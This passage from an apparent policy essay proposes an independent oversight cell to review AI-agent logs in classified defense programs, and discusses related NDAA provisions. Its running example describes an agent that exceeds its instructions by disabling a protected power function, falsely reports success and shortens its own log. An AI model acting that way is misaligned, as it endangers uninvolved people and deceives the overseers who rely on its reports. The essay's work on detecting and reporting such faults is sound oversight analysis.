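So a cell without good software would be nearly useless, and even a cell with good software would usually miss an act that left a single trace. Reading every flagged entry would take a cell about four times as large. Eight people might therefore be too few if they were the only reviewers, but they could act as a second check and leave most of the reading to each program's own staff. If a program's reviewers miss half of all wrong acts, and the cell independently catches half of those, together they catch 75%. The benefit shrinks if the cell tends to miss the same acts as the program's reviewers, which is another reason to recruit its members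 from elsewhere.

The cell would also have to grow with the number of agents. If 120 compartments instead of twelve used agents, the same eight people could read under 3% of the flagged entries. Outsiders cannot work out the right size because the number of SAPs is secret.

Eight people would be enough to look for faults that many agents share. Without a cell, the SAP central office could notice that twelve compartments had each reported one odd event in a month, twice the normal total, but it would not know whether the events resembled one another. A cell could read the twelve entries and find out in a day.

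Suppose that odd events come in five equally common kinds, one of which is an agent shortening its own log, and that the cell finds eight of the twelve are the same kind. If the events were unrelated, the chance of eight or more being the same kind would be 5 × Σ C(12, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 12, or about 0.3%. The cell would then have strong evidence of a shared cause, though that cause could still be harmless, such as a new setting that makes every agent condense its records.

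### Live review and the power to halt an agent

Nobody could follow the port agent live by reading its log. It averages about 830 actions an hour, which one reviewer would need about 42 hours to check at three minutes per action. Live review would require software that monitors for particular actions, with a person on call.

The cell could do more good before the mission. A member who had read the orders could ask the unit to block any command that would affect the power supply unless the commander approved it. A suitable time to ask would be during the written legal review, which already must take place before the department makes a SAP's capability available to its major commands for planning, and which includes reviewing the capability as a weapon. The review documents could also explain what an agent using the capability may access or change and how the unit will keep its log.

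During a mission, the cell should probably only be able to warn the commander, not halt the agent. Letting a cell halt an agent mid-mission would be as dangerous as letting a supplier do it, and the commander knows things about the mission that a reviewer may not. Each warning should be recorded so that, if the commander ignores it, someone can later ask why.

The case for a power to halt agents is much stronger between missions. The cell could suspend an agent until the unit had fixed the fault, and the commander could appeal to the Deputy Secretary, who would have to decide within a few days. Without this power, the cell might end up like the analysts who warned about the A-12, whose superiors heard the warnings but carried on as before. The power would also give units more reason to hide problems from the cell, so it is important that members can open the logs themselves.

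### Keeping the cell independent

A small team that works closely with secret units may come to share their views. Its members would rely on those units to explain what orders meant and might hope to work for them one day.

In *Who's Tackling Classified AI?*, Deeks (2023) proposes gathering the views of many cleared officials on how agencies should use AI, after some basic training in what it can do. She responds to a similar objection, that this lets the fox guard the henhouse, by arguing that national security officials are surprisingly diverse, and that a diplomat and a CIA officer will not see an issue identically. This is a reasonable defense of surveying many officials, but a weaker defense of a cell, because two reviewers with different backgrounds may still have the same reasons not to annoy a powerful commander.

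Testing would provide better protection. From time to time the inspector general could plant invented faults in copies of real logs and see how many the cell reported. If it reported 10 out of 20, its true reporting rate would probably be between 30% and 70%, which is a rough estimate but far better than none. If the rate fell over time, the inspector general would have to find out why. The cell might have grown too friendly with the units, it might have too much to read, or its software might be failing.

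The cell should send serious findings to the Deputy Secretary and the inspector general at the same time. This would keep warnings from stalling below the Deputy Secretary, as one did on the A-12, and prevent either official from burying them alone. Patel suggests that Congress make agencies' internal overseers answerable directly to the relevant committees. For a waived SAP, those overseers would normally answer to the few members and staff allowed to know about it.

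A defense secretary who disliked the cell could also shrink it, as Hegseth did with the testing office. Patel wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices, with staff dedicated to evaluating AI. Congress has already given some testers weaker protection. Section 1507 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber assessment and red teams (people who test defenses by attacking them), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

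### Reporting a fault without revealing the mission

A cell would be much less useful if it could tell nobody outside the compartment what it had found. Other programs may run the same model, and the developer's engineers need to understand a fault before they can fix it. Fortunately, a description of what an agent did wrong often doesn't need the target, the place or the method. After the port mission, the cell could send out a notice like this:

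> This agent fault notice is classified Secret, and its header gives the affected model and version. An operator told an agent to switch off one function of a system and leave another alone. The agent used a quicker method that switched off both, then reported success and shortened its own log. A reviewer confirmed the fault by comparing the log with the instructions. The error could have injured people who had nothing to do with the task. A tester can reproduce the fault in a sandbox by giving the agent two functions that are quicker to switch off together than separately and forbidding it to touch one of them. Programs that use this version should search their logs for actions against anything their instructions protect. Until a corrected version is available, a person should approve each such action in advance.

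The notice reveals nothing about ports, radars, hospitals or the secret software, but another program could use it to check its own agents the same day. A cleared engineer at the developer could build the test and see whether a new version passed it.

Programs already have to write this kind of description. Each new SAP's draft classification guide must describe the expected effect of its secret capability at two levels, one for people inside the program and one for people with only an ordinary clearance. A program may declare that it can release nothing at the lower level, and some would surely say the same about fault notices. To keep this from becoming routine, the cell could give the program ten working days to object to particular words and let the director of the SAP central office settle any dispute.

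Leaving out the mission does not remove all the risk. The port's engineers know that their radar and power failed together, so if a spy showed them the notice, they might guess who had attacked them. The cell could make this harder to guess by releasing its notices in batches every few months, but other programs would then run the faulty agent for longer. If only one secret program used a particular model, even the version number could identify that program. And when a fault lies in how an agent uses one piece of secret software, the cell may be unable to describe the fault without revealing the method, so the notice would have to stay inside the compartment.

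### The defense acts for fiscal 2026 and 2027

Congress sets defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 law requires a team of senior technology officials to develop a standard way of assessing the Defense Department's AI models, including their performance, testing and security.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the framework is not due until June 2027, and that the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. An agent that 40 people use inside a compartment would not count, however dangerous its work. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the excluded systems may include some of the most consequential and the hardest to monitor.

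The team is led by the department's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for spreading AI through the department. Patel notes that AI chiefs across the national security agencies have this double role, and suggests separating the two functions. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon is therefore unlikely to create a strong cell unless Congress tells it to.

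The fiscal 2027 act could do that, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and that the House also attached a disputed voter ID bill. The Senate's version had stalled eight days earlier, when a motion to begin debate got only 50 votes to 46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

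Then Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because the outgoing Congress had little time left to negotiate it. In December, twelve senators asked leaders to remove its provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to start again.

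The House provision most useful to a cell is section 1501, which would create a single program for reporting AI incidents across the department. MeriTalk lists the program in the bill the House passed, but the details here come from a May subcommittee text, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, and may have changed since.

Under that text, an incident includes any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails". The power cut would meet both criteria. A designated official would receive the reports, look for trends and warn other users. The program would include a way to share logs and would protect people who reported incidents in good faith from retaliation. If an incident required a department-wide response, the responsible unit would have to show that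 its fix was in place before it could keep using the system. This requirement comes close to the power to halt an agent between missions.

It is uncertain whether the program would reach SAPs. It covers AI systems "within the Department of Defense" and makes no exception for SAPs, so on a plain reading SAP managers would also have to report incidents. But section 1501 never mentions SAPs and does not give the designated official or any staff access to them. The existing admission rules would presumably still apply, so a SAP manager could obey the law by sending a vague report that the official could not check.

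The committee could have removed the doubt by naming SAPs explicitly, as another section of the same bill does. One added sentence could state that section 1501 covers SAPs and put the designated official and a small staff on the yearly list of people with access to all of them. That would come close to creating a cleared oversight cell. Without reviewers of its own, the program would still depend on someone noticing an incident, which may not happen. The port unit, for example, thought its mission had gone well.

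Section 1513 would require the department, within a year, to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that supports or influences decisions about using force. The new policies would have to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability". The department would decide what is appropriate, and the text does not specify who should do the auditing or whether they must be independent. It is also unclear whether blinding a radar with software counts as using force, and so whether the section would cover an agent that does this.

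Section 1521, the one that names SAPs, calls for a plan to modernize the networks that carry SAP and Top Secret information. The plan must cover how much computing power the networks need for AI, cybersecurity risks, and ways to share data more easily. Easier sharing might help a reviewer match records from different compartments. But none of the required contents concerns agent logs or the people who would read them. Congress could add both with little difficulty, because it is much easier to design a network with a reviewer's account and a tamper-proof log than to add them after the agents are deployed.
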